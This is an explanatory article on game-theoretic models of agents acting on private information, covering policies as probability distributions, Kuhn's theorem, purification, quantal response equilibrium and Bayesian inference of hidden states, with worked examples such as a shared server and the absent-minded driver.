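# Modelling agents that act on private information: policies as probability distributions over actions

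## The model: private states, random choice and feedback from outcomes

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers whose choices affect one another, such as drivers on a road network, firms in a market, computers on a shared radio channel or programs built on language models. In most such systems, no one has complete information. A driver knows how late she is for work but can only guess how much of a hurry other drivers are in. She sees part of the traffic and picks a route. The drivers' combined choices determine who is delayed, which changes how much of a hurry each driver is in next time.

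Economists, computer scientists and control engineers model these situations in much the same way. They call anything that chooses actions an *agent*, whether it is a person, a firm or a program. Each agent has a *private state*, which is everything its choice depends on that others cannot see, such as its needs, costs or memories. It also has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which agents act on a shared state that everyone sees and their actions together influence the next state. In three papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which agents hold private information about themselves. The *partially observable stochastic game* combines these two branches of game theory, with both changing states and private information, and is the general model behind the work described here.

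Some researchers use the model to infer what an agent knows or wants from its actions, and others use it to predict how a crowd will behave. Success at one may not carry over to the other. For example, a forecast that 70 percent of drivers will take the bridge can be right every morning without identifying which drivers will take it.

### One round of the loop

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) explains a scheme for sharing scarce things without money, using the example of two cars that meet at a junction where only one can go first. Every driver holds a balance of credits, called karma, that nobody can buy or sell, and bids some of them for priority. The higher bidder goes first and gives up the karma they bid, which the scheme then distributes among all the drivers.

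Suppose two drivers each have 9 credits, and only one is in a hurry. A driver's private state consists of her urgency and her balance. She observes her own state but never her opponent's, although in the laboratory version of the game she learns the opposing bid after the round. Her policy maps her state to a bid, possibly at random. For example, the hurried driver might bid 6 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. In this round she draws 6 from that distribution and the other driver draws 2. The outcome depends on both bids, and here the hurried driver goes first. Her payoff is the value of not waiting, which is high because she is in a hurry. She then pays 6 credits and each driver receives 3 from the redistribution, so she enters the next round with 6 credits and the other driver with 12.

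Feedback from outcomes connects an agent's choices over time. *Dynamic Population Games* (Elokda, Censi and Bolognani, 2021) gives the example of a bird whose readiness to fight over prey depends on its hunger, while the result of the fight changes how hungry it will be. The paper distinguishes an agent's *type*, which never changes, from its *state*, which does. The next state depends on the agent's own action and on the distribution of states and actions among the other agents. An agent's current state therefore partly reflects other agents' past choices, including those it did not observe.

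Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, point out that an agent often does not learn what the others did, or even which of them acted, and that it may not know its own payoff unless some observation reveals it. The paper also distinguishes public observations from private ones. When a dealer turns a card face up, all the players learn its value and learn that the others know it too. If each player had instead peeked at the card in secret, they would all know its value, but none would know that the others did.

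### The partially observable stochastic game

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes the general model as a tuple, an ordered list of ingredients:

G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Z, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀)

- N is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the set of states. One state s describes everything relevant at a given moment; at the junction, that means both drivers' urgency and both balances. The part of s that only agent i observes belongs to that agent's private state.
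- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists what everyone does.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state and the joint action.
- Z(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agents receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) once joint action a has led to s′. Their errors may be correlated, as when fog hides the road from every driver at once.
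- Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is agent i's payoff for the round.
- γ, the discount factor, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's. It is at least 0 and below 1, and at γ = 0 only the present round counts.
- b₀ is the probability distribution from which the first state comes.

Most of the literature works with a restricted version of this model. With one agent, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision-maker with imperfect sensors. If instead every agent observes the full state, it becomes Shapley's stochastic game. In Harsanyi's Bayesian game, nature draws each agent's type once, at the start, and shows it only to that agent. Agents then act on their types, and nothing that happens changes anyone's private information, so there is no feedback from outcomes.

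When all agents receive the same payoff, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. There is a best joint policy, and the agents' only difficulty is coordination. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80 percent of the time and must choose a door without talking to the other. Together they score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a penalty if they choose different doors. With a penalty of 2 points, they do best to follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals yields an expected −0.4, and they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an expected 0. The signals are equally accurate in both versions, but an onlooker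 who saw the rescuers' choices could work out their signals in the first and would learn nothing about them in the second, so how much an action reveals about a private state depends on the payoffs as well as on the information.

### Policies, beliefs and equilibrium

An agent that cannot see the state can base its choice on its *history* hᵢ, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a function πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) that assigns a probability to each action after each possible history. This assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that the agent never forgets what it has observed or done. Real agents do forget, and *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) allows for this by using two rules. The first picks an action based on the current contents of memory. The second updates the memory based on its old contents, the action taken and the new observation.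 Perfect recall is the special case in which the second rule only adds to memory.

Histories grow without limit, so a lone agent does well to compress them into a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, and the factor Z reweights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state. Suppose an object is in one of two rooms with equal probability and a sensor identifies the correct room 85 percent of the time. One reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The agent needs to keep only the probabilities of the two rooms, 0.97 and 0.03, and can discard the readings.

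With a second agent, a belief about the state of the world is no longer enough, because what happens next also depends on the other agent's action, and that action depends on a history the first agent has never seen. The other agent's beliefs about the first agent's history matter too, and so on without end. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, no finite summary is enough. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) handles the problem over a fixed number of rounds by defining a belief as a probability distribution over both the state of the world and the plans the other agents might be following.

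A *best response* is a policy that does as well as possible against given policies of the others. Write π₋ᵢ for everybody's policies except agent i's, and uᵢ for agent i's expected payoff. Then

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = the set of policies πᵢ that maximise uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

If the other agents' policies stay fixed, an agent can treat them as part of its environment, and finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent problem. But this no longer holds if the other agents are also learning, because the environment keeps changing.

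A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies π\* in which π\*ᵢ belongs to BRᵢ(π\*₋ᵢ) for every agent i, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In some games, every equilibrium requires agents to randomise. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If both make definite choices, the loser could have won by switching, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability one half.

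Equilibrium means that the agents' policies are mutually consistent, and Garrido-Merchán stresses that this does not imply that agents will reach it. There can also be more than one equilibrium. For example, if two agents score a point whenever they send the same symbol, it is an equilibrium for both to always send 0 and another for both to always send 1, and each earns the maximum score. But an agent trained to always send 0 will score nothing when paired with one trained to always send 1.

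Finding good policies also takes a lot of computation, even in very small problems. Bernstein and colleagues tested their algorithm on two radio nodes that share one channel. Each node has a private buffer that holds one message, two messages sent at once collide, and after each step each node gets a noisy reading of whether a message got through. With two actions and two possible readings, a four-step plan must specify an action at 15 points, so each node has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible plans. With a fifth step, each has more than two billion. Their computer had two gigabytes of memory, which was enough to list every three-step plan but not every four-step plan. By discarding plans that no belief could justify, they reached the fourth step and found a pair of plans with a value of 3.89 successful messages out of a possible 4. People and programs that cope with longer problems of this kind must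 be using methods that need less computation than exact optimisation.

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. Its private state consists of the information the model uses that others cannot see. This is the model's context, which holds its instructions and a record of past observations and actions, and any notes the program fetches from memory. The model uses this information to compute a probability distribution over outputs. This distribution is the policy, as defined in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), and the program samples an action from it.

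An agent may have less private state than it appears to. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, consider a chatbot that hosts the word-guessing game using only the public conversation. While two words still fit the revealed letters, the correct reply to some guesses depends on which one is the secret. The conversation is the same in both cases, so the chatbot's distribution over replies is also the same and cannot be right for both words. The chatbot has no secret word unless its designers add a private memory that lasts from turn to turn.

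### A shared server

In a small example, a large population shares a server, and in each round every agent either sends a job or waits. Each agent's private state is either *urgent*, which makes a job worth 3 to it, or *relaxed*, which makes a job worth 1. Sending reduces an agent's payoff by 4m, where m is the share of the population that sends, because a crowded server is slow. Waiting gives a payoff of 0. Agents are relaxed in the next round if they send and urgent if they wait. Each agent maximises only its payoff in the current round, so γ = 0.

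Let u be the share of agents who are urgent and m the share who send, and suppose u lies between 0.25 and 0.75. An urgent agent gains by sending if 3 − 4m is positive, which means m is below 0.75. A relaxed agent gains only if m is below 0.25. If fewer than a quarter of the agents sent, all of them would want to, and if more than three quarters did, none would. Between those limits, only the urgent agents want to send. The only consistent outcome is therefore that exactly the urgent agents send, so m = u, and this is a Nash equilibrium of the round. Agents who waited then become urgent, so the next u is 1 − m. Starting from u = 0.7, the population behaves as follows.

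| Round | Urgent share u | Share sending m | Cost of sending 4m | Payoff to each sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

It alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 for ever. Only a population that starts at exactly 0.5 stays where it is.

Agents here do not see each other's private states, but they can predict traffic without them. An agent that knows last round's traffic m also knows that the current urgent share is 1 − m, and can work out this round's traffic in advance. Traffic still swings even though every agent forecasts it perfectly.

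The swings lower average earnings and divide them unevenly between two groups that differ only in their starting state. Averaged over the population and over two rounds, an agent earns 0.34 per round, compared with 0.5 in a population resting at u = 0.5. The 70 percent who were urgent at the start always send in the crowded rounds and earn 0.2 every other round. The remaining 30 percent always send in the quiet rounds and earn 1.8 every other round.

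Within these limits, an urgent agent's best response is to send with probability 1, and a relaxed agent's is to send with probability 0. Agents randomize when too many of them are urgent. At u = 0.9, the urgent agents cannot all send, because the cost would exceed what a job is worth to them, and they cannot all wait, because sending to an empty server would cost nothing. In a symmetric equilibrium, each urgent agent sends with probability 5/6, so m is 0.75 and urgent agents are indifferent between sending and waiting. From there the population swings between 0.25 and 0.75.

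Other models produce similar cycles, often for different reasons. In *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022), all agents respond to the current population at the same time, agents of the same type switch together or not at all, and the population can jump back and forth within a small cycle. *Performance Analysis of Dynamic Equilibria in Joint Path Selection and Congestion Control* (2025) considers computers that keep moving to the least-used network path, so each path in turn becomes the busiest. The agents in these models overshoot because they react to what others are doing just before those others move. The agents in the server example don't make this mistake. Their cycle comes entirely from how sending and waiting change what they need next, although it does depend on all of them acting at the same time. Elokda, Censi and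 Bolognani consider unsynchronised moves a more natural assumption for large populations, which is a reason not to expect such regular alternation outside the example.

### Three assumptions

The server example is easy to analyse because it makes three assumptions, each of which could be false while the other two hold.

The model assumes that each agent can be described by a policy, a stable rule linking its private state or history to the probabilities of its actions. Population totals cannot establish this, because the same totals have two standard readings, which Elokda and colleagues set out. If 70 percent of a population sends, seven agents in ten may always send while the others never do, or every agent may send with probability 0.7. The two readings give quite different forecasts for any single agent. The probabilities also need not be all-or-nothing, as they are in exact best response.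 In a logit response, for example, they rise smoothly with expected payoff.

The example also uses an average to represent the other agents, since m is all that an agent has to know about them. If 10,000 agents each send independently with probability 0.7, the actual share will rarely differ from 70% by more than one percentage point. With ten agents, it will often differ by ten points or more. A larger population reduces this variation only to the extent that the agents' choices are independent, and agents that run the same software or read the same news may all err in the same direction. A mean-field equilibrium, in which a policy is optimal given the population's distribution and also reproduces that distribution, relies on this assumption.

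Finally, the agents respond optimally. On the server, they forecast m correctly and then choose the better action, which depends on how far ahead they look. An agent stuck in the crowded rounds could wait once while urgent, giving up 0.2, then send in the following quiet round for 1.8 and stay on the better schedule permanently. The change is worthwhile when 1.8γ exceeds 0.2, so the cycle breaks down if agents give the next round more than a ninth of the weight of the present one.

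## What the probabilities in a policy stand for

An observer who knows the shared server well but nothing of the agent about to use it might write that the agent "sends with probability 0.5". That statement could be true for at least four different reasons.

If a policy gives sending and waiting a probability of 0.5 each, the agent may be randomising deliberately, for example by tossing a coin. It may follow a definite rule that depends on something the observer cannot see, such as whether sending is urgent. It may come from a population in which half the agents always send and half always wait, so the 0.5 measures the observer's uncertainty about which type it is. Or its decision process may be noisy, as when a tired person misjudges the traffic.

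Language-model agents usually have such noise built in. The model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program picks a token with probability proportional to exp(score/T). The operator sets T, the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, while a temperature close to zero makes the program pick the top-scoring token almost every time. The operator can therefore change how random the agent is without changing what the model has learned.

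These accounts agree on one round and can differ on two.

| Source of the 0.5 | Sends in round 1 | Sends in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tosses a fresh coin each round | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The agent sends exactly when urgent, with u = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the agents always send, half always wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fresh noise each round, favouring neither action | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The zero arises because an urgent agent that sends becomes relaxed, and then waits. To tell the coin from the fresh noise, an observer has to intervene, perhaps by giving a person more time to decide or by setting a program's temperature to zero, since watching for longer is not enough. A language model may draw each token independently, but the agent's first action stays in its context and changes the scores for the second, so its two choices need not be independent.

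### Drawing a plan once or choosing step by step

Game theorists distinguish two ways of randomising over several rounds. An agent with a *mixed strategy* picks a complete plan at random before play begins and then follows it. An agent with a *behaviour strategy* picks an action at random at each decision, with probabilities that can depend on what it has seen and done. Garrido-Merchán points out that the policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) of the general model is a behaviour strategy.

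In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behaviour strategies are interchangeable for an agent with perfect recall. For every strategy of one kind, there is a strategy of the other kind that reaches each point of the game with the same probability, whatever the others do. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, gives the conversion from mixed to behaviour strategies. The probability of an action at some step is the total probability of all plans that fit the agent's past actions and include this action, divided by the total probability of all plans that fit those past actions.

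Suppose that before round 1 an agent picks one of two plans, "always send" or "always wait", with equal probability. In round 1 it sends with probability 0.5. In round 2 the formula gives a probability of sending of 0.5/0.5 = 1 if it sent in round 1, and 0/0.5 = 0 if it waited. An agent that tosses a coin in round 1 and then repeats its choice therefore behaves exactly like one that picked its plan beforehand. The gap between 0.25 and 0.5 in the table is evidence about whether the second choice depends on the first, but not about when the agent tossed its coin.

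Converting a mixed strategy into an equivalent behaviour strategy relies on the agent's memory. For example, a firm might leave its decisions in the two rounds to two clerks who never speak. If the manager first tosses a coin and gives both clerks the same instruction, the firm sends twice or waits twice, each with probability 0.5. If the clerks toss their own coins instead, they will sometimes disagree, and they can rule this out only if both always send or both always wait. The firm lacks perfect recall because the second clerk does not know what the first one did, so its mixed strategy has no equivalent behaviour strategy.

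Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, note that Kuhn also proved a converse, which most textbooks omit. If every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall. Their paper studies agents that have not thought of some of the available actions and so cannot include them in a plan made in advance. Kuhn's main result still holds for the plans these agents can conceive of, provided they do not invent false memories of how they got where they are. The converse holds only under the strong condition that an agent's awareness stays constant along each path of play.

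A game without perfect recall, in which a player forgets something they once knew or did, may have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018).

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make it worthwhile to act at random. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He should leave the motorway at the second exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

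He has only two definite plans, since he must do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these plans earns 0.5. But suppose he continues with probability p at each exit, drawing afresh each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

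Tossing a coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25, and the best value, p = 2/3, gives 4/3. He can continue at one exit and turn off at the other only by choosing at random at each exit. No mixed strategy allows this, so Kuhn's equivalence fails here in the opposite direction from the example of the firm with two clerks.

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a result that they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If a lone decision-maker never confuses an earlier decision with a later one on the same path, some definite plan does at least as well as any random one. Anyone who reads a policy's probabilities as deliberate randomising therefore has to give the agent a reason to randomise, such as this kind of confusion or an opponent who would exploit predictable behaviour.

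The example has a second puzzle. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so when he finds himself at an exit he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he then recalculates a single p to use at every exit, the best value is 1/3, so he seems to have a reason to abandon the plan he found optimal. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. The arithmetic supports them if the driver at an exit controls only what he does there. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, turning off now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

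### Types: definite choices that look random

The hidden cause of an agent's behaviour is usually something more ordinary than a missing memory, such as a firm's costs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considers two competing firms that do not know each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

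Harsanyi replaced this endless series of beliefs about beliefs with a single probability distribution for the opening lottery, which assigns types. Two draws determine the firms' costs and finances, and two more determine how much each firm knows about the other. A firm's type consists of the two draws about its own finances and knowledge. Both firms know the joint probabilities of all four draws.

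A firm's policy can be deterministic, with one price for each type, while a rival who cannot see the type faces a distribution of prices. The same mathematics covers an agent that sends when urgent and an agent that always sends. The two differ in whether the hidden cause changes between rounds, which is why their entries in the table are so different. Harsanyi's main construction requires everyone's beliefs to come from the same known lottery, although the paper later relaxes this requirement.

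Types also help with an awkward feature of Nash equilibrium. An agent that randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it mixes, so its own payoffs cannot explain its probabilities. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) illustrates this with a soldier on night guard and an officer who may inspect. The soldier gets 2 for staying awake, 3 for sleeping undisturbed and −10 if the officer catches him asleep. The officer gets 3 for not inspecting an alert soldier, 2 for inspecting one, 1 for catching the soldier asleep and 0 for failing to. In equilibrium the soldier sleeps with probability 0.5, because this makes the officer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The officer inspects with probability 1/13. A harsher punishment would lower the officer's probability of inspecting but leave the soldier's probability of sleeping unchanged.

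Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that people deliberately choose the probabilities in their policies. A child playing matching pennies tries to guess what the opponent will do, or to mislead them, rather than consulting a random device. One alternative is to treat the probabilities as other agents' beliefs about what the child will do. But then the equilibrium predicts very little, since it allows any action that is a best response to those beliefs.

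Harsanyi offered a better answer in 1973, now known as *purification*. If each agent's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only it knows, almost every agent strictly prefers one action and takes it. The proportions of agents taking each action are still close to the probabilities in the random equilibrium.

In the server example, when 90 percent of agents are urgent, each urgent agent sends with probability 5/6 in equilibrium. If an urgent job is instead worth 3 plus a private amount, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, urgent agents don't randomise, and each sends if its job is worth more than the cost 4m. The traffic these choices produce is then m = 0.734, so the cut-off is about 2.94 and 81.6 percent of urgent agents send. That share is 83.1 percent if the private amounts are ten times smaller, and it approaches 5/6, or 83.3 percent, as they shrink to zero.

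Osborne and Rubinstein object to explanations that rest on factors the agents themselves consider irrelevant. For example, if a manager's decisions depend on what the manager eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. This objection mostly does not apply to purification, because the private factor affects the agent's payoff and so gives the agent a reason to act. Their complaint that modellers seldom identify the hidden factor still applies. Purification also does not specify whether the factor is new each round or stays the same for a given agent, and a forecast of what an individual will do next depends on which it is.

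### From private shocks to the logit response

Purification lets the private shocks shrink to zero. Models of noisy choice keep them at a definite size. Let ū(a) be an agent's expected payoff from action a, given what the others do, and suppose the agent picks the action with the highest value of

λū(a) + ε(a)

Here ε(a) is a private shock to action a, and λ is the weight of payoffs relative to shocks. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow the standard extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution, so each is at most x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ).

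To find the probability of choosing a, first fix its shock at x. Action a then beats another action b if ε(b) is below x + λū(a) − λū(b), which has probability exp(−e⁻ˣ · e^(λū(b) − λū(a))). Multiply these probabilities together for all the other actions, and multiply by the density of ε(a) at x, which is e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ). The exponents add up, and the product is

e⁻ˣ exp(−S e⁻ˣ), where S = Σ_b e^(λū(b) − λū(a))

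with the sum running over all actions, including a. Integrating over every possible x gives 1/S, so

P(a) = e^(λū(a)) / Σ_b e^(λū(b))

With two actions, the *logit response* chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ)), where Δ is the first action's payoff advantage. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches an exact best response. Assuming that the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution is largely a convenience. Normally distributed shocks give a different rule, probit, as *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* explains.

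*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) compares the logit with an older rule in which an action's probability is its share of the total payoff. The older rule does not work when payoffs are negative, and its predictions change if every payoff rises by the same amount. The logit avoids both problems because it depends only on payoff differences.

The formula matches the one for sampling from a language model, with 1/T in place of λ, but a model's scores for tokens are not expected payoffs. A researcher who fits λ to a language-model agent's choices therefore measures how its actions vary with payoffs, and should not expect to recover the temperature T.

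### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, an agent's expected payoffs depend on what the others do, and they are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium in which every agent takes the others' noise into account. In its logit form, a *quantal response equilibrium* is a set of policies π such that, for every agent i and action a,

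πᵢ(a) = e^(λuᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b e^(λuᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ))

The policies on the right produce the policies on the left, so agents make errors in their choices but correctly believe how often others err. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, stress that this approach differs from purification because the shocks remain.

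Keeping the noise can reverse a prediction. With λ = 1, the soldier who faces a loss of 10 sleeps with probability 0.06, compared with 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium, because his own payoffs now directly affect what he does.

Part of Kuhn's equivalence also fails when choices are noisy. In 1998 McKelvey and Palfrey extended the model to games with several steps, with separate noise at each decision, and found that its predictions depend on how the modeller lays out the game. With λ = 1, an agent that makes a single noisy choice among outcomes worth 1, 0 and 0 picks the best with probability 0.58. If it first decides whether to take the best outcome, and chooses between the other two only if it declines, the probability is 0.73.

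On the server with u = 0.5 and λ = 1, traffic of 0.5 makes sending worth 1 to an urgent agent and −1 to a relaxed one. Urgent agents therefore send with probability 0.731 and relaxed agents with probability 0.269. Total traffic is 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.5, the same as under best response. It is also 0.5 for every other value of λ, so traffic counts from this population can't be used to estimate how noisy its members are. Tracking individual agents does provide information about noise, because under exact best response no agent sends twice in a row, whereas at λ = 1 a randomly chosen agent does so with probability 0.13.

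Away from the balanced point, noise also changes the totals. If the urgent share starts at 0.7 and λ = 1, only 55 percent send in the first round. The urgent share goes from 0.70 to 0.45 to 0.51, so the swings die out within a few rounds. The cycle under exact best response was permanent only because the agents responded without noise.

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not show what the shocks are. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that they could be mistakes in calculating payoffs or real influences on payoffs that the model omits. If the omitted influences are private and independent across agents, the equilibrium is that of a Harsanyi game with the shocks as types. The agents' choices are the same under both interpretations, but their payoffs differ. At traffic of 0.5, an urgent agent that never errs earns 1 per round.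 If the shocks are mistakes, an urgent agent with λ = 1 earns only 0.73. If they are real differences in value that average zero, that agent always picks what is better for it and earns 1.31. Better information about traffic might help the agent if the shocks are mistakes, but not if they are real differences in value.

Haile and colleagues also proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game, provided every action has some chance of being chosen and the modeller can freely choose the distribution of shocks. For example, an agent might choose between an action with a payoff of 1 and another with a payoff of 2. The worse action gets a shock of +2 nine times in ten and −18 the tenth time, and the better action gets no shock. Both shocks average zero, yet the agent picks the worse action 90 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply in their 2018 primer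 that applications nearly always assume independent shocks with the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, an agent cannot choose the worse of two actions more than half the time. Researchers usually tighten the test by also requiring one model to fit several versions of a game. A good fit is therefore evidence for quantal response only to the extent that the model could have failed to fit under these restrictions.

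## Mathematical results on inferring hidden states from partly observed actions

An observer who knows an agent's policy can use Bayes' rule to work out from an action how likely each private state is. Suppose half the agents on the shared server are urgent, and the observer monitors one of them through a channel that reports the wrong action 20 percent of the time. The channel reports "send".

If agents best-respond exactly, urgent agents always send and relaxed agents never do. The channel reports "send" for 80 percent of urgent agents and 20 percent of relaxed ones, so an agent reported as sending is urgent with probability 0.80. Under the logit response with λ = 1, urgent agents send with probability 0.731 and relaxed agents with probability 0.269. The channel then reports "send" for 64 percent of urgent agents and 36 percent of relaxed ones, so the probability is 0.64. If half the agents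 always send and half always wait, the probability is 0.20 after the first round, because sending makes an agent relaxed and the habitual senders are therefore the relaxed ones.

In general, let b(x) be the probability that the observer gives to private state x before the report, Z(o | a) the probability that the channel reports o after action a, and π the policy that the observer assumes. The updated belief is

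b′(x) ∝ b(x) · Σₐ Z(o | a) π(a | x)

To follow the agent into the next round, the observer also applies the transition probabilities:

b⁺(x′) ∝ Σₓ Σₐ b(x) π(a | x) Z(o | a) T(x′ | x, a)

After one report of "send", the three assumptions give these results.

| Assumed policy | Urgent now | Urgent next round | Sends next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logit response, λ = 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
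| Half always send, half always wait | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The estimate of the agent's next state is the same in every row because the next state on the server depends only on the action, and all three populations send equally often. The estimates of the agent's present state and next action differ widely between rows.

The assumed policy limits how much an observer can learn from more reports. Suppose the reports alternate between "send" and "wait", as they would if the agent were an exact best responder on a clear channel. After three reports, an observer who assumes exact best response is 98.5 percent sure of the agent's next state, and approaches 100 percent as the pattern continues. An observer who assumes λ = 1 is 89 percent sure after three reports and never gets past 90 percent, because an agent that makes errors may have broken the pattern in the latest round.

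The observer may also be unable to tell a noisy agent from a noisy channel. In each private state, an exact best responder seen through a channel with a 36 percent error rate produces "send" reports at the same rate as a logit responder seen through a channel with a 20 percent error rate, so the observer cannot tell them apart from a single round. Over two rounds, the chance that both reports are "send" is 23 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second, so the observer would need well over a thousand pairs of rounds to tell the difference with any confidence.

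### Beliefs and policies depend on each other

The observer above has no effect on the agent, but when agents watch one another, each has a reason to consider what its actions reveal. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) analyses another pair of agents with one-message buffers and a shared radio channel. Each agent receives a new message with probability 0.5 per round. If its buffer is full, the new message is lost and the agent's payoff falls by 2. Both agents gain 1 if exactly one of them transmits, and messages that collide stay in their buffers. Each agent sees who transmitted but cannot see the other's buffer.

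Suppose agent B's buffer is full with probability 0.5, and B stays silent. Let q be the probability that B transmits when it has a message. Bayes' rule gives the probability that B's buffer is full in the next round:

(0.75 − 0.5q) / (1 − 0.5q)

If B always transmits when it can (q = 1), its silence means that the buffer was empty. Only a new arrival can have filled it since, so the probability that it is now full is 0.5. If B never transmits (q = 0), its silence gives no information about the buffer, and the probability is 0.75.

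This difference matters in the next round. Suppose that round is the last and that agent A has just transmitted alone, so A's buffer is full with probability 0.5. In the equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues compute, both agents transmit if they can when the probability that B's buffer is full is below 2/3, and a B with a message then expects a payoff of 0. At 2/3 or above, A stays silent, and a B with a message gets a payoff of 1. B therefore gains if A thinks that B's buffer is probably full, which gives B a reason to stay silent more often. But doing so makes B's silence weaker evidence that its buffer is empty, so B's choice of policy and A's interpretation of the silence depend on each other.

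Game theorists call this *signalling*. According to Ouyang and colleagues, it can arise when an agent's private information will matter later, to that agent or to others. If the information won't matter after the current round, nobody needs to infer it.

### Cutting off beliefs about beliefs

Neither agent sees the other's buffer, so A and B also face the endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi's opening lottery handles it when agents receive private information once, but the beliefs at every level keep changing if they receive more in every round.

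One solution is to stop at a fixed depth. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) describe the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process* (interactive POMDP), which they first published in 2005. An agent in this framework holds a belief over pairs, each made up of a world state and a model of the other agent. That model can be simple, such as "each action is equally likely", or it can include the other agent's beliefs and preferences and the assumption that it chooses rationally.

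After each round, the agent updates its belief about every such pair:

1. It uses the model of the other agent to compute the probability of each action that agent might have taken.
2. It works out how the world would have changed after each pair of actions, and gives more weight to cases that fit its own observation.
3. It considers each observation that the other agent might have received, and simulates how that agent would have updated its own belief.

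The third step creates the regress, because the simulated agent may be simulating the first one. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end the regress by defining agents in levels, starting at level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as random noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent models agents up to level 1, and so on.

One example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door, and -1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time. In the last round, an agent should open a door only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the prize is behind it. An agent playing alone that hears two growls from the left is 97 percent sure that the tiger is there.

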